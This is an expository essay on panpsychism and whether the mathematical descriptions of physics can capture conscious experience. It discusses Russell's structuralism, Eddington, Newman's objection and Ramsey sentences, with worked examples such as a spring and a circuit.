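# Panpsychism and the Mathematical Description of Consciousness

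## What is being asked, and three ways a description can capture experience

Panpsychism is the view that mind, in at least some simple form, is a fundamental feature of the natural world and exists throughout it. The word joins the Greek for "all" and "soul". Philosophers in ancient Greece and India held versions of the view, and its prominent defenders in the nineteenth century included Arthur Schopenhauer and William James. It became less popular in the mid-twentieth century but has since revived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*, its present defenders see it as a middle way between physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different kinds of thing.

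Part of the modern case for panpsychism depends on mathematics. Physicists describe the world in equations, and philosophers disagree about whether equations, however accurate, can describe what it is like to feel something. Some panpsychists and some scientists of consciousness think they already do, either because experience is what the equations are about or because the quality of an experience is a structure that mathematics can describe. Others think that a mathematical description gives only structure and behaviour.

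Suppose an observer has a complete physical description of a person drinking coffee: the state of every particle in the cup, the mouth and the brain, and the laws by which those states change. With enough computing power, the observer could work out which molecules bind to receptors on the tongue, which drift up into the nose, which nerve cells fire in response, and that the drinker will say "a bit burnt" and reach for the milk. Does the observer now know how the coffee tastes? The philosopher Philip Goff, a leading defender of panpsychism, thinks not. In the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, he says that physical science uses a purely quantitative vocabulary, while consciousness involves qualities, such as the smell of coffee. But the observer does seem to know something about the taste, for instance that it differs from the taste of tea. How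 much the observer knows depends on what it means for a description to capture an experience, and people who argue about this often mean different things.

### The terms

Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has experience when there is something it is like for that system to be in the state it is in. For example, there is something it is like for a person to taste coffee, but most people would say there is nothing it is like for the cup to hold it.

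The quality of an experience is how it feels, such as the bitterness of the coffee or the redness of red. Many authors call these qualities "qualia". The usual examples are colours, tastes and pains, but *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) argues that the spread-out feel of visual space and the feeling of time flowing are also qualities, and need explaining just as much as colour does. On that view, the qualities of the drinker's experience include the bitterness, the feeling that the warmth is in the mouth, and the feeling that the aftertaste comes later.

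Structure is the pattern of relations among a set of things, leaving aside what the things are. Bertrand Russell defined it precisely in his 1919 *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*. He maps a relation by marking a point for each thing it connects and drawing an arrow wherever the relation holds. Two relations have the same structure, on his definition, when the same map fits both. For example, "is the father of", applied to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob, gives two arrows in a row. "Passes the parcel to", applied to three clerks along a counter, gives the same map, so the two relations have the same structure.

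Mathematicians call this kind of likeness an isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing of two sets that preserves all the relevant relations. The London Underground has a near example. Harry Beck, an electrical draughtsman, modelled his Tube map on the circuit diagrams he drew at work, according to Transport for London's *Original 1933 Tube map*. Some colleagues complained that it looked too much like a circuit. Beck replied with a joke version made of electrical components, including an aerial and an earth, on which the Bakerloo line became "Bakerlite", according to Mapping London's *Mind the Map*. The staff magazine printed it two months after the first maps came out, under the title *The Underground "Straight Eight" Electric Skit-Set Circuit Diagram*, according to Google Arts & Culture.

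Suppose that the joke diagram keeps every connection of the real one. Then pairing each station with its component is an isomorphism for the relation "is directly joined to". A reader of either drawing could count the steps from one point to another, or find a point whose removal would cut the network in two. Nobody could tell from the pattern alone whether trains or currents run along the lines. An isomorphism only has to preserve the relations under consideration. Beck's map keeps the railway's connections but not its distances, so it is isomorphic to the railway with respect to which stations are joined, but not with respect to how many miles apart they are.

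Dynamics is how a structure changes over time, which covers everything a system does, including the drinker's wince and the remark about burnt coffee.

That leaves the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. A thing's intrinsic properties depend only on how it is in itself, while its extrinsic properties depend partly on its relations to other things. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), is mass, which is intrinsic, and weight, which is extrinsic. The philosopher David Lewis's test is whether perfect duplicates must share the property. A perfect copy of the coffee cup on the Moon would have the same mass as the original but a different weight. Being an uncle is also extrinsic, since a man's perfect duplicate need not have any nieces or nephews.

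A property can be both intrinsic and structural. A ball's roundness is intrinsic to the ball, yet it plausibly consists only of spatial relations among the ball's parts. The philosopher Derk Pereboom therefore calls roundness a relatively intrinsic property and reserves "absolutely intrinsic" for properties that do not rest on relations at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains. When panpsychists speak of the intrinsic nature of matter, they mean its absolutely intrinsic properties. Grasso and colleagues instead use "intrinsic structure" to mean relations among the parts of a single experience. The phrase is consistent because these relations belong to the experience as roundness belongs to the ball.

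### What panpsychists claim

In an interview with Gareth Cook for *Scientific American*, Goff describes panpsychism as the view that the basic constituents of the world, perhaps electrons and quarks, have extremely simple experience. The much richer experience of people and animals somehow comes from the experience of the smallest parts of their brains. He adds that this doesn't make everything conscious, since a panpsychist can hold that the particles in a rock have experience but the rock itself doesn't. Some panpsychists instead ascribe the basic experience to the cosmos as a whole.

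Panpsychism does not require electrons to have thoughts. An article in Philosophy Now rejects the caricature of electrons with existential angst, and takes being conscious to mean having subjective experience of some kind. A particle's experience might differ radically from anything humans know. This makes the view easier to accept, but the philosopher Amy Kind raises the worry that properties sufficiently unlike human experience may not deserve to be called experience. The panpsychist can reply by appealing to the definition of experience. However strange an electron's state may be, there is supposed to be something it is like to be in it, and that is a substantial claim even if nobody knows how to check it.

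Panpsychism is a claim about where experience is found, and by itself it doesn't settle how much of an experience a mathematical description can convey. A panpsychist might think that the equations of physics are about experience in the way a telephone number is about a person. Someone could know the number and learn nothing from it about what the person is like.

### Tracking, matching and entailment

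The most modest answer to the coffee question is that the description covers only behaviour. It lets the observer predict what the drinker will do, but not learn what the coffee tastes like. Anyone who thinks the description captures more than behaviour should say which of three grades it reaches.

Let s be a state of a system, such as the drinker's state at the first sip. Let d(s) be the description of s and e(s) the experience that goes with s.

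A description *tracks* experience when any difference in experience comes with a difference in the description, so if e(s) and e(t) differ, then d(s) and d(t) differ. Equivalently, some rule φ takes each description to the right experience, so that e(s) = φ(d(s)). Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The description can still change without the experience changing, since moving an atom in the drinker's toenail changes the description but presumably not the taste.

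It is easy for a description to track experiences. Suppose a laboratory assigns code numbers to tastes at random, and lemon juice gets 5, honey gets 6 and vinegar gets 88. Each taste has its own code, so the codes track the tastes perfectly, and anyone with the laboratory's key can go from number to taste. But the order and spacing of the numbers have nothing to do with how the tastes compare. Lemon juice is numbered next to honey and far from vinegar, although it tastes more like vinegar.

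It also matters which cases the rule has to cover. Many dualists accept that a complete physical description tracks experience among systems that obey the actual laws of nature, because they think additional laws tie experience to matter. They deny that it tracks experience in every conceivable case, because they think they can coherently imagine a physical duplicate of the drinker who feels nothing.

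A description *matches* experience when it tracks experience and also contains relations with the same form as the relations among experiences. For example, one relation among tastes is "x is more like y than like z". A matching description has a corresponding relation, perhaps a comparison of distances between points, that holds among d(s), d(t) and d(u) exactly when the taste relation holds among e(s), e(t) and e(u). The two structures are then isomorphic, once descriptions that go with the same experience count as one. The corresponding relation must already belong to the description. If the laboratory could declare afterwards that 5 is "close" to 88 because lemon juice tastes like vinegar, even random codes would match.

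A colour wheel is a description of this better sort, at least for hue. Someone who has never seen colour could learn from it that orange lies between red and yellow, and that red is nearer to purple than to green. She could predict which of two paint samples other people will call closer to a third. Yet she seems to have no idea how any of these colours looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses much the same case and concludes that such comparisons seem not to capture the quality itself.

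On a perfectly even wheel, the distances do not determine which point is red, because moving every colour name one place round leaves them all unchanged. Human colour experience may well be less regular than that, and on a lopsided wheel perhaps only one labelling would fit. She could then pick out the point for red. The wheel doesn't settle the hard part of the dispute, which is whether picking out that point, with a rich enough structure around it, would ever amount to knowing what red is like. Even Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), who think that quality is structure, hold in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that two experiences must have the same relations to other experiences to be the same, but that having the same relations is not direct evidence that they are the same.

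A description *entails* an experience when someone who knew only the description could work out what the experience is like. A good enough reasoner could derive the rule φ from the description, whereas the laboratory's key has to come from outside it. Biologists identified genes with DNA by a similar deduction. A gene is by definition the unit of hereditary transmission, and biologists found that stretches of DNA do that job, so it follows that genes are stretches of DNA. The philosopher Joseph Levine holds that a good scientific explanation should always let us deduce the thing explained in this way. It is hard to see what definition would allow such a deduction for the coffee's bitterness, because "bitterness" does not seem to mean "whatever does such-and-such a job".

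A toy world shows how a description can do well on the other two grades and fail on this one. Williams (2025), in *Structure & Quality*, starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and adds a rule that makes a cell redder the more neighbours it has and bluer the fewer. The on-off pattern determines the colours, and redder cells are more crowded, so there is some matching as well. But the colours never affect the pattern, so a person who had only the black-and-white grid could predict its whole future and never suspect that there were colours. Williams believes that qualities cannot be derived from structure from first principles, and built the toy world to fit that belief, so it illustrates the possibility but is not evidence that the real world is like this.

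If a description entailed experiences, it would have to track them, since a sound reasoner can't reach two different answers from the same description. It would also contain, at least implicitly, the relations among them, because anyone who could work out what two tastes are like could work out how alike they are.

So a neuroscientist and a philosopher may seem to contradict each other when both are right. Suppose the neuroscientist can tell from a brain recording which of ten coffees a person is drinking, and which of the others that person would find most similar. When she says that science describes the taste of coffee, she means tracking and matching. The philosopher replies that science leaves the taste out, because someone who had never tasted coffee could not get the taste from her data. He is denying entailment. They disagree only if she also claims entailment, or if he denies that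 her method could work.

### Who stands where

The physicist Carlo Rovelli rejects the idea of a gap. In *There Is No 'Hard Problem Of Consciousness'* (2026) he treats the first-person account and the scientific one as two perspectives on the same events. He isn't a panpsychist in the full sense either, since in *Relations and Panpsychism* (2021) he argues that the relational character of modern physics undermines the motives for panpsychism.

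The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who co-wrote both 2026 papers on intrinsic structure, makes the strongest claim for mathematical description. His integrated information theory holds that all quality is structure, so the right causal structure should fully account for an experience.

The philosopher David Pearce (2015) holds that the equations of physics give a complete formal description of the world and that their solutions yield the values of qualia. "Yield" could mean anything from tracking those values to entailing them, but he also says that experience reveals the intrinsic nature of the physical, which suggests that one has to have the experiences to know what the values stand for.

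Physics gives us behavioural structure, Goff writes in *Is Panpsychism Inconsistent with Physics?* on Conscience and Consciousness (2019), and panpsychism is the proposal that experience underlies it. Views of this kind are called Russellian monism, after Russell, who thought that physicists' equations give only abstract properties of changes and leave open what changes.

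## What the equations of physics say about the things they describe

Russell's view, which philosophers call structuralism about physics, is that physics describes only structure and dynamics. Someone who had learned all of physics would therefore know how things are arranged and how that arrangement changes, but not what the things are in themselves. Russellian monists usually build on this thesis, but a philosopher can accept it and reject the rest of their view.

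### Russell on interpretation

Russell (1927), in *The analysis of matter*, starts with arithmetic. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano had shown that all of arithmetic follows from five axioms about three undefined ideas (zero, number and successor). Russell points out that the axioms hold of any endless series that has a first term and one next term after each, such as the even numbers. If "1" names the number two, "2" names four and "4" names eight, then "1 + 1 = 2" expresses the truth that two and two make four. "2 × 2 = 4" is also true if "×" means "multiply and then halve". Every theorem stays true under such a change. The axioms do not pick out the ordinary numbers, so a reader who wants those has to bring them in from elsewhere, a step Russell calls interpretation.

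Physics needs interpretation too, and it matters more there than in geometry. A geometer can treat a point as a list of coordinates and stay within pure mathematics, but a physicist who wants to know whether the laws are true has to connect them with something in the world. Astronomers calculate the future positions of the sun and moon, and their result doesn't include anyone seeing an eclipse, yet the evidence for the theory is that people do see one. Russell complains that this connection between the calculation and what people see is "vague and casual" compared with the mathematics.

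Russell also argues that physicists can discover only structure. We learn about the physical world by perceiving its effects on us. He assumes that if two things we perceive at the same moment differ, their causes differ too. Colours and sounds fall into an order, so their causes must fall into a corresponding order. But two series can share an order and be alike in no other way. The groove of a gramophone record, for example, has the same structure as the music but makes no musical sound until somebody plays it. We can therefore infer only the mathematical properties of the causes from what we perceive. Even this knowledge is incomplete, because different causes can produce the same perception. Two glasses of water may look and taste the same although one of them carries typhoid.

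The argument assumes that causes and effects are alike in structure, which Russell says he takes for granted. Its conclusion would not follow if we had some other access to matter. Russell thinks we do have such access to our own perceptions, which he holds are events in our brains that we know by more than their structure. So he never held that we can know only structure, and Elkind and Shipley argue that later philosophers have been wrong to class him as an epistemic structural realist, someone who limits our knowledge of the world to its structure. He does hold, though, that we know a good deal about the structure of events nobody perceives and nothing about their quality. In 1959 he remarked that the equations do not specify what it is that changes, and the remark ends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, with "physics is silent".

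### Eddington's elephant

The astronomer Arthur Eddington reached a similar conclusion by pointing out that both the inputs and the result of a physics calculation are instrument readings. In *The nature of the physical world* (1928), he imagines an examination question about an elephant sliding down a grassy hillside. The candidate can ignore everything about the elephant except its mass of two tons, which is what the pointer showed when the animal stood on a weighing machine. The 60° slope is where a plumb line falls on a protractor, and a coefficient of friction replaces the soft turf. The answer is a time, which could be read off a watch.

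Eddington considers the objection that a pointer reading can't slide down a hill as an elephant can. He accepts that something in the world corresponds to the elephant's bulk, but thinks we can't know its nature. The laws of physics connect the quantities in the problem, because they let a physicist work out the readings of other instruments from the reading of one.

Structuralism holds that whatever a physicist says about electrons will be about how they relate to other things and affect them. This doesn't depend on Eddington's claim that physics deals only in instrument readings. The structuralist claim applies even if the physicist thinks that electrons exist and that the readings are merely evidence of them.

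Eddington recalls that the old textbooks defined mass as "quantity of matter" and then prescribed a way of measuring it that had no bearing on the definition. In practice, a body's mass is its resistance to force, so the same push accelerates a more massive body less. A force is whatever accelerates bodies. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, and measuring it requires a ruler and a clock. Rulers and clocks are made of matter, and a good ruler keeps its length when forces act on it. The definitions therefore lead back to force and matter without specifying what mass is in itself.

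Physicists can measure mass without knowing what it is in itself. If a compressed spring pushes apart two trolleys on a smooth track, and one moves off at twice the speed of the other, it has half the mass. The experiment gives the ratio of the two masses, so if one trolley is replaced by a standard kilogram, it gives the other's mass in kilograms. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a 1996 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that to specify a particle's mass is to specify its propensity to accelerate under certain forces. Likewise, he describes a proton as whatever causes interactions of a certain kind. He says this pictures the world as a "giant causal flux", with no account of what does the causing.

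Eddington found the same circle in Einstein's theory of gravitation. The law of gravitation is about quantities called potentials. Physicists calculate the potentials from intervals between events, which they measure with scales and clocks made of matter. Matter is whatever has mass, momentum and stress, which Einstein's theory defines in terms of the potentials. Eddington compares this to a version of "The House that Jack Built" in which the last line leads back into the first.

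Such a circle of definitions is legitimate. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 each describe one unknown in terms of the other, and together they determine that x is 6 and y is 4. Physicists can determine the ratios among masses in much the same way. But every term in the circle gets its meaning from its relations to the others.

### A spring and a circuit

Two simple machines show how much the form of an equation gives and how much has to come from outside it. Attach a block of mass m to a spring of stiffness k, and let the block slide on a frictionless table. If x is the block's distance from its resting place, then

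m x'' = −k x

where x'' is the block's acceleration. The minus sign means that the spring always pushes or pulls the block back towards the resting place.

Now connect a coil of wire to a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on a pair of plates. Let q be the charge on the plates, C the capacitance (how much charge the plates hold per volt) and L the inductance of the coil (how strongly it opposes changes in the current). If the wires have no resistance, then

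L q'' = −q/C

where q'' is the rate at which the current changes.

Replacing x with q, m with L and k with 1/C turns the equation for the block into the equation for the circuit, so anything that follows mathematically from one also follows from the other, with the same substitutions. If the block starts from rest at a distance A, its position after t seconds is A cos(ωt), where ω is the square root of k/m. If the capacitor starts with a charge Q and there is initially no current, its charge after t seconds is Q cos(ωt), where ω is the square root of 1/(LC).

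Suppose the block has a mass of 0.5 kilograms and the spring a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, while the coil has an inductance of 0.5 henries and the capacitor a capacitance of 0.02 farads. In both cases ω is 10, and a full cycle takes about 0.63 seconds. When the block is 0.03 metres to one side, the spring pulls it back with a force of 1.5 newtons. When the capacitor holds 0.03 coulombs, the voltage across it is 1.5 volts. About 0.16 seconds after release, the block passes its resting position at 0.3 metres per second. At the same point in the circuit's cycle, the capacitor is uncharged and the current is 0.3 amperes. The block then overshoots, and the capacitor charges the opposite way.

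Each state of the block, meaning its position and velocity, has a partner state of the circuit in which the charge and current have the same numerical values. The pairing is an isomorphism, because one state of the block leads to another after a given time exactly when the first state's partner leads to the second's in the same time. Engineers used such correspondences in analogue computers, circuits they built to solve problems about moving machinery.

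The equation m x'' = −k x can describe a block on a spring, but its form doesn't make it an equation about a block. A student who found it on a blackboard, with numbers but no units, could work out how long each oscillation takes but wouldn't know whether to look for a spring or a coil. The letter m helps only because physicists have agreed to use it for mass. Units help more, but they refer the student to procedures, such as laying a ruler along the table for metres or connecting a meter for coulombs. The equation doesn't contain these procedures, and to follow them the student must already be able to recognise things like a ruler.

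This example is limited, because a description that used more of the equations of physics would distinguish the two machines. Moving a magnet near the coil changes the current, for instance, but moving one near the wooden block does not affect its motion. However, the complete set of physical laws also has a form, so the same question arises about it.

Eddington imagines Utopia, a world with better stars, cities and animals than ours, which obeys all the laws of nature but doesn't exist. Its clocks keep time with its planets, and a physicist who used only the laws could never show that it was unreal. Eddington thinks we recognise the actual world because consciousness is in contact with it, and this is part of his argument from physics to mind. The mathematician Max Newman objected to Russell in 1928 that a form without any interpretation amounts to almost nothing.

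Interpreting the symbol m doesn't reveal an intrinsic nature, because it only connects m with whatever moves the pointer on a scale, which is another relation. But the word "mass" may refer to more than physicists know about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the possibility that "mass" and "charge" name intrinsic natures, and says that physical theory is neutral on whether they do. On that reading, structuralism concerns what physicists commit themselves to when they state a theory, and leaves open what their words refer to.

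### Shape, and two ways of being intrinsic

Mass, charge and force all have to do with what things do, but shape seems different. A ball is round whatever surrounds it, and physicists describe shapes, so they seem to describe at least one intrinsic property. The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Alyssa Ney have both raised this objection. Mass might seem to be another such property, since it is the textbook example of an intrinsic one.

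Pereboom's distinction between relatively and absolutely intrinsic properties gives the structuralist a reply. To state it exactly, he uses the idea of grounding. A grounds B if A makes B necessary and B exists in virtue of A. His definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, amount to this:

- P is a *relatively intrinsic* property of X if P is an intrinsic property of X, and extrinsic properties of X or of X's parts ground P.
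- P is an *absolutely intrinsic* property of X if P is an intrinsic property of X, and no extrinsic properties of X or of X's parts ground P.

A ball's roundness is relatively intrinsic, which means it is an intrinsic property that results from extrinsic properties of the ball's parts. Each point's distance from the centre is extrinsic to that point, but if every point on the surface is five centimetres from the centre, the ball has to be round, and it is round because the points are there. Structuralists can therefore restate their thesis as the claim that physics describes only extrinsic and relatively intrinsic properties, and the ball is no longer a counterexample. Mass is not a counterexample either, since physicists specify only how a thing with mass responds to forces.

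The idea comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Descartes had held that matter is essentially extension in space. Leibniz argued against him that a body's extension consists in its having many parts that exist side by side. The reply seems to need those parts, since the shape of an extended thing without parts could hardly consist of distances between them. Physicists treat electrons as points, which have no shape, so this may not matter in practice. Philosophers still dispute whether the distinction gives Russellian monists everything they need, and Stoljar is among those who doubt it.

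Stoljar's *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism* sets out an argument that draws on John Locke, who listed size, shape, position and solidity among the basic qualities of bodies. An empty region of space can have the same size and shape as a ball, but it isn't solid. To be solid is to resist penetration by other things, which is a disposition, a matter of what would happen if something pushed. A chair's tendency to make people uncomfortable is also a disposition, and the chair has it because of some other property, such as its shape. If solidity works the same way, the ball must have a further property that makes it solid, and nothing on Locke's list can be that property. Some philosophers deny that a disposition needs a further property behind it.

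### Fields and quantum states

Stoljar thinks it plainly false that we can still understand only the properties on Locke's seventeenth-century list, since scientists now know about fields, quantum wave functions and the identity of matter and energy. But he quotes an answer the philosopher David Armstrong gave in 1961, that these newer things themselves "dissolve into relations, or dispositions to have relations".

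Armstrong's answer works well for fields. If the electric field at some point has a strength of 200 newtons per coulomb, then a charge of one millionth of a coulomb at that point would feel a force of 0.0002 newtons. The number means that conditional statement, with a direction added. In a passage that Alter and Nagasawa quote in *What is Russellian Monism?* (2012), the philosopher Simon Blackburn makes the general point that we know the size of a field only through its effects on other things, so science finds "only dispositions all the way down".

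Quantum states don't provide a clear exception. A measurement of an electron's spin along a vertical axis gives either up or down. The electron's quantum state assigns a number to each result, say 0.6 to up and 0.8 to down, and the squares of these numbers are the probabilities, 36% and 64%. Reversing the sign of both numbers would not change the probabilities in any experiment, so physicists count this as the same state. Reversing only one sign leaves the probabilities of up and down unchanged, but for a measurement along a suitable horizontal axis, the chance of one result drops from 98% to 2%. The signs therefore affect measurements only through whether they agree, which is a relation between the two numbers.

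A physicist can consistently regard the quantum state as a real thing with a nature of its own, but her description of it would still consist of numbers, a rule for how they change, and a rule for turning them into probabilities. Nobody knows whether a future theory will be of the same kind, so some Russellian monists limit their claim to current physics.

### Structure and behaviour

Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, notes that "structural", "relational", "extrinsic" and "dispositional" are not interchangeable, though writers on this subject often treat them that way, since dispositions, for example, are not relations. Alter and Nagasawa show how "relational" can mislead. Standing next to someone who is in pain is a relational property, but a philosopher who thinks that physics leaves out pain won't agree that it is merely structural. Defining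 structure to exclude all words for experience would assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether structure leaves out experience. Alter and Nagasawa propose that "structure" should mean the arrangement of things in space and time together with the causal laws that connect them.

The word "behaviour" needs similar care. A full physical description covers a thing's internal arrangement as well as its outward behaviour, which is easy to miss when Goff describes what physics gives us as behavioural structure. Suppose two sealed boxes each have two wires coming out. One contains a capacitor of 0.02 farads, and the other contains two capacitors of 0.04 farads connected end to end, which together also have a capacitance of 0.02 farads. Assuming ideal components, any voltage across the wires produces the same current in both boxes, so nobody could tell them apart by their outward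 behaviour. Their full physical descriptions still differ, because one box contains a single capacitor and the other contains two.

Opening the box, however, reveals only more structure. A physicist describes each capacitor inside by how its voltage depends on its charge, and the plates by the positions of their particles and the forces between them. At every level she finds parts, distances and the effects that parts have on one another.

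The difference between inner structure and outward behaviour still matters a great deal for theories of experience. If experience is just behaviour and dispositions to behave, as behaviourists hold, then two systems that would respond alike to everything can't differ in what they feel. Tononi ties experience to internal causal structure, so he can say that they differ. Both positions are compatible with structuralism about physics.

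The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts the point he credits to Russell and Eddington, but he doesn't think it belittles physics. In the London Review of Books (2013), he writes that a vast number of claims in current physics are true or very nearly true, including formulae such as F = ma and the inverse square law of gravitation. These are truths about quantities and relational structures that the concrete world really has. When the distance between two bodies doubles, the gravitational attraction between them falls to a quarter. It could have fallen to an eighth, so a physicist who discovers the actual ratio learns something about matter itself.

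Strawson holds that physicists can't discover the intrinsic nature of reality in so far as that nature is more than its structure. This allows structure to be part of what a thing is, as roundness is part of what a ball is. He is still sure that reality is more than structure, because he thinks that something concrete must have the structure. He adds that his case for taking experience to be physical would hold even if he were wrong about the limits of physics. If physicists did have some non-numerical knowledge of what charge or spin is like, he thinks it wouldn't give anyone a good reason to believe that matter can't have experience.

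## Newman's objection: how little is said by structure alone

Strawson's physicist learns something about matter when she discovers the inverse square law. But if we take Russell's strictest statements of his view, it is hard to see what she learns. Newman attacked Russell on this point.

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, restates Russell's view as the claim that some relation R arranges the things in the external world into a structure W. Physicists may know W in great detail, but all they know about R is that it exists. Newman objects that for any collection of the right size, some relation arranges it into W. We can therefore learn only how many things there are from Russell's claim.

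### Four things in a ring

One of Newman's examples is a society of four people, A, B, C and D. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. A map of this society has four dots on a circle, with a line joining each dot to its neighbours.

Suppose an astronomer announces that some relation arranges Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars in a ring of this kind. We can verify this without observing the planets. We can assign one planet to each dot in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If we call two planets "linked" when their dots are neighbours, linking is a relation that arranges the planets in a ring, so the announcement is true. Any of the 24 assignments would work, but they produce only three different relations, because rotating or flipping the ring leaves every planet with the same neighbours.

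| Planet opposite Mercury | Linked pairs |
|---|---|
| Earth | Mercury–Venus, Venus–Earth, Earth–Mars, Mars–Mercury |
| Venus | Mercury–Earth, Earth–Venus, Venus–Mars, Mars–Mercury |
| Mars | Mercury–Venus, Venus–Mars, Mars–Earth, Earth–Mercury |

The same announcement would be true of sweet, sour, salty and bitter. It could be false only if there were more or fewer than four things.

Newman's theorem generalises this. For any structure, and any collection C with as many members as the structure has elements, some relation on C has exactly that structure. To prove it, we pair the elements of the structure one-to-one with the members of C, which is possible because there are equally many of each, and write p(x) for the member paired with x. We then define a relation on C that holds between p(x) and p(y) exactly when the original relation holds between x and y. This definition makes the pairing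 an isomorphism. The proof also works for infinite collections and for relations among three or more things.

The proof assumes that a relation is nothing more than a list of the things it connects. Frigg and Votsis (2011) explain that, on this assumption, one can always define a relation with a given structure by putting objects into ordered groups, as long as there are enough objects.

### Real relations and trivial ones

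The obvious reply is that linking is not a real relation among planets, because somebody made it up by writing a list. Newman considers this reply and calls such relations "fictitious", meaning that their only property is that they hold between the things they do. Russell could then say that a real relation gives the world its structure.

Newman answers with another set of four, made up of events named a, α, β and γ. One relation holds between a and each of the others but between no other pair. If it is defined only by listing those pairs, it is fictitious. But "are denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between the same pairs, and it isn't just a list. He argues that anyone who knows one structure of the world can use its map to name the events, and can then build relations like this one for any other structure.

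Russell therefore has to say that the relation is important as well as real. But he claims to know nothing about these relations except which things they connect, so he cannot compare their importance. Importance would have to be a basic, unanalysable quality of the world, which Newman finds absurd. Newman adds that even if someone found a suitable class of relations, Russell would still need evidence that some structures have no relation in that class.

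Most people would still say that sharing an alphabet has nothing to do with how events are connected. They can say so because they understand the relation, but on Russell's account nobody understands relations among unperceived events in that way.

### Ramsey sentences

According to Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985. They applied it to the Ramsey sentence, a device invented by the philosopher Frank Ramsey that many structural realists use to state what a theory conveys about unobservable things. A theory's Ramsey sentence keeps the words for things we can observe and replaces every other term with "there is something that". In an example Frigg and Votsis take from the philosopher Grover Maxwell, the theory is that if a radium atom decays, a nearby Geiger counter clicks.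 Its Ramsey sentence replaces "radium" and "decays" with unnamed properties, saying that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, a Geiger counter clicks.

A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences, so the Ramsey sentence leaves out nothing testable. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, gives an example of what it does leave out. A physicist proposes that "before" orders the instants of time in the way that "less than" orders the real numbers. If "instant" and "before" count as theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence is that some relation orders some set of things in that way. By Newman's theorem, this is true if the world contains at least as many things as there are real numbers. It would be true even if time came in separate ticks, as long as there were enough other things, such as points of space.

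A model of a theory is a structure in which everything the theory states is true. The general result, which Frigg and Votsis call the Cardinality Theorem, is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that agrees with all the observable facts and contains the right number of unobservable things.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, then the real world, together with relations that make it true, is a model of the required kind. To prove the converse, we start with such a model, pair its unobservable things with the real ones, and copy its relations across, as in the proof of Newman's theorem. The copies are relations on real things, and they make the Ramsey sentence true.

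Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that this procedure turns physics into mathematics. If a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, they argued, its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided there are enough things. Ketland found that this is nearly right. In his analogy, ordinary arithmetic plays the part of the observable facts. A certain theory proves of each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks some property, yet also proves that some number has the property. Everything the theory implies about plain arithmetic is true, but the ordinary numbers can't be the arithmetical part of any model of it, because none of them could have the property. So besides having true observable consequences, a theory must have a model that fits the observable facts as a whole. This correction doesn't help the structural realist much, since the only further condition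 on unobservable things is still their number.

### Russell's letter

*Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2018) prints Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928. In it, Russell concedes that his statements that we know only the structure of the physical world are "either false or trivial", and is "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He adds that he hadn't really meant them, and had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events are continuous in space and time. He had also assumed that they can overlap in a common region, a relation he calls co-punctuality, which we can perceive among our own perceptions.

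Frigg and Votsis call this a climb-down, and say that Russell went on developing his structuralism without returning to the theorem. Landini thinks Russell saw the objection as answered. He bases this on Russell's parenthetical remark that a claim about the number of things is less trivial than it seems if the number is finite. Landini proposes that Russell meant "not finite". If events form a well-ordered series (one in which every group of events has a first member), a finite number of them can have only one pattern of order, while an infinite number can have many.

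Russell corrected the typed letter by hand, but it shows no sign of a missing word. Even if the suggestion were right about Russell, it wouldn't answer Newman's objection. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be put in their usual order, or in the order 2, 3, 4 and so on, with 1 after all the rest. These patterns differ, but any collection of the same infinite size has relations with each pattern, so from the claim that one of these relations exists we still learn only the collection's size.

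### Knowing some relations directly

Russell's repair is close to Newman's own. Newman concludes that we must directly understand what it means for two unperceived events to be next to each other or to overlap, and can then infer the structure this particular relation gives the world. But he warns Russell that this repair has problems. We learn what "next to" means from our perceptions, and would have to extend the idea to cover events inside atoms. And if we can know one relation directly, it is fair to ask why we can't also know other things that aren't structural.

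The philosopher Holger Lyre applies the same remedy to the claim that brain states represent the structure of the world. According to Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (2024), Lyre holds that the sense organs encode the same spatial and temporal relations that hold in the outside world, such as differences in time. Kleiner points out that this concerns what a perceiver can know and isn't a general account of structural claims in science. Lyre's remedy also depends on a causal link between the world and the senses, and *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends Newman's objection to every theory that explains perception by such a link.

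A similar proposal exists for Ramsey sentences. In *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, Cruse denies that structural realism collapses into anti-realism. Cruse notes that we can observe some relations, such as "larger than", in ordinary cases and still apply them to things too small to see, so these relations can keep their names in the Ramsey sentence. However, Frigg and Votsis report a theorem by Peter Ainsworth showing that we then learn which observable relations hold among unobservable things, but still nothing about unobservable relations such as "has greater isospin than".

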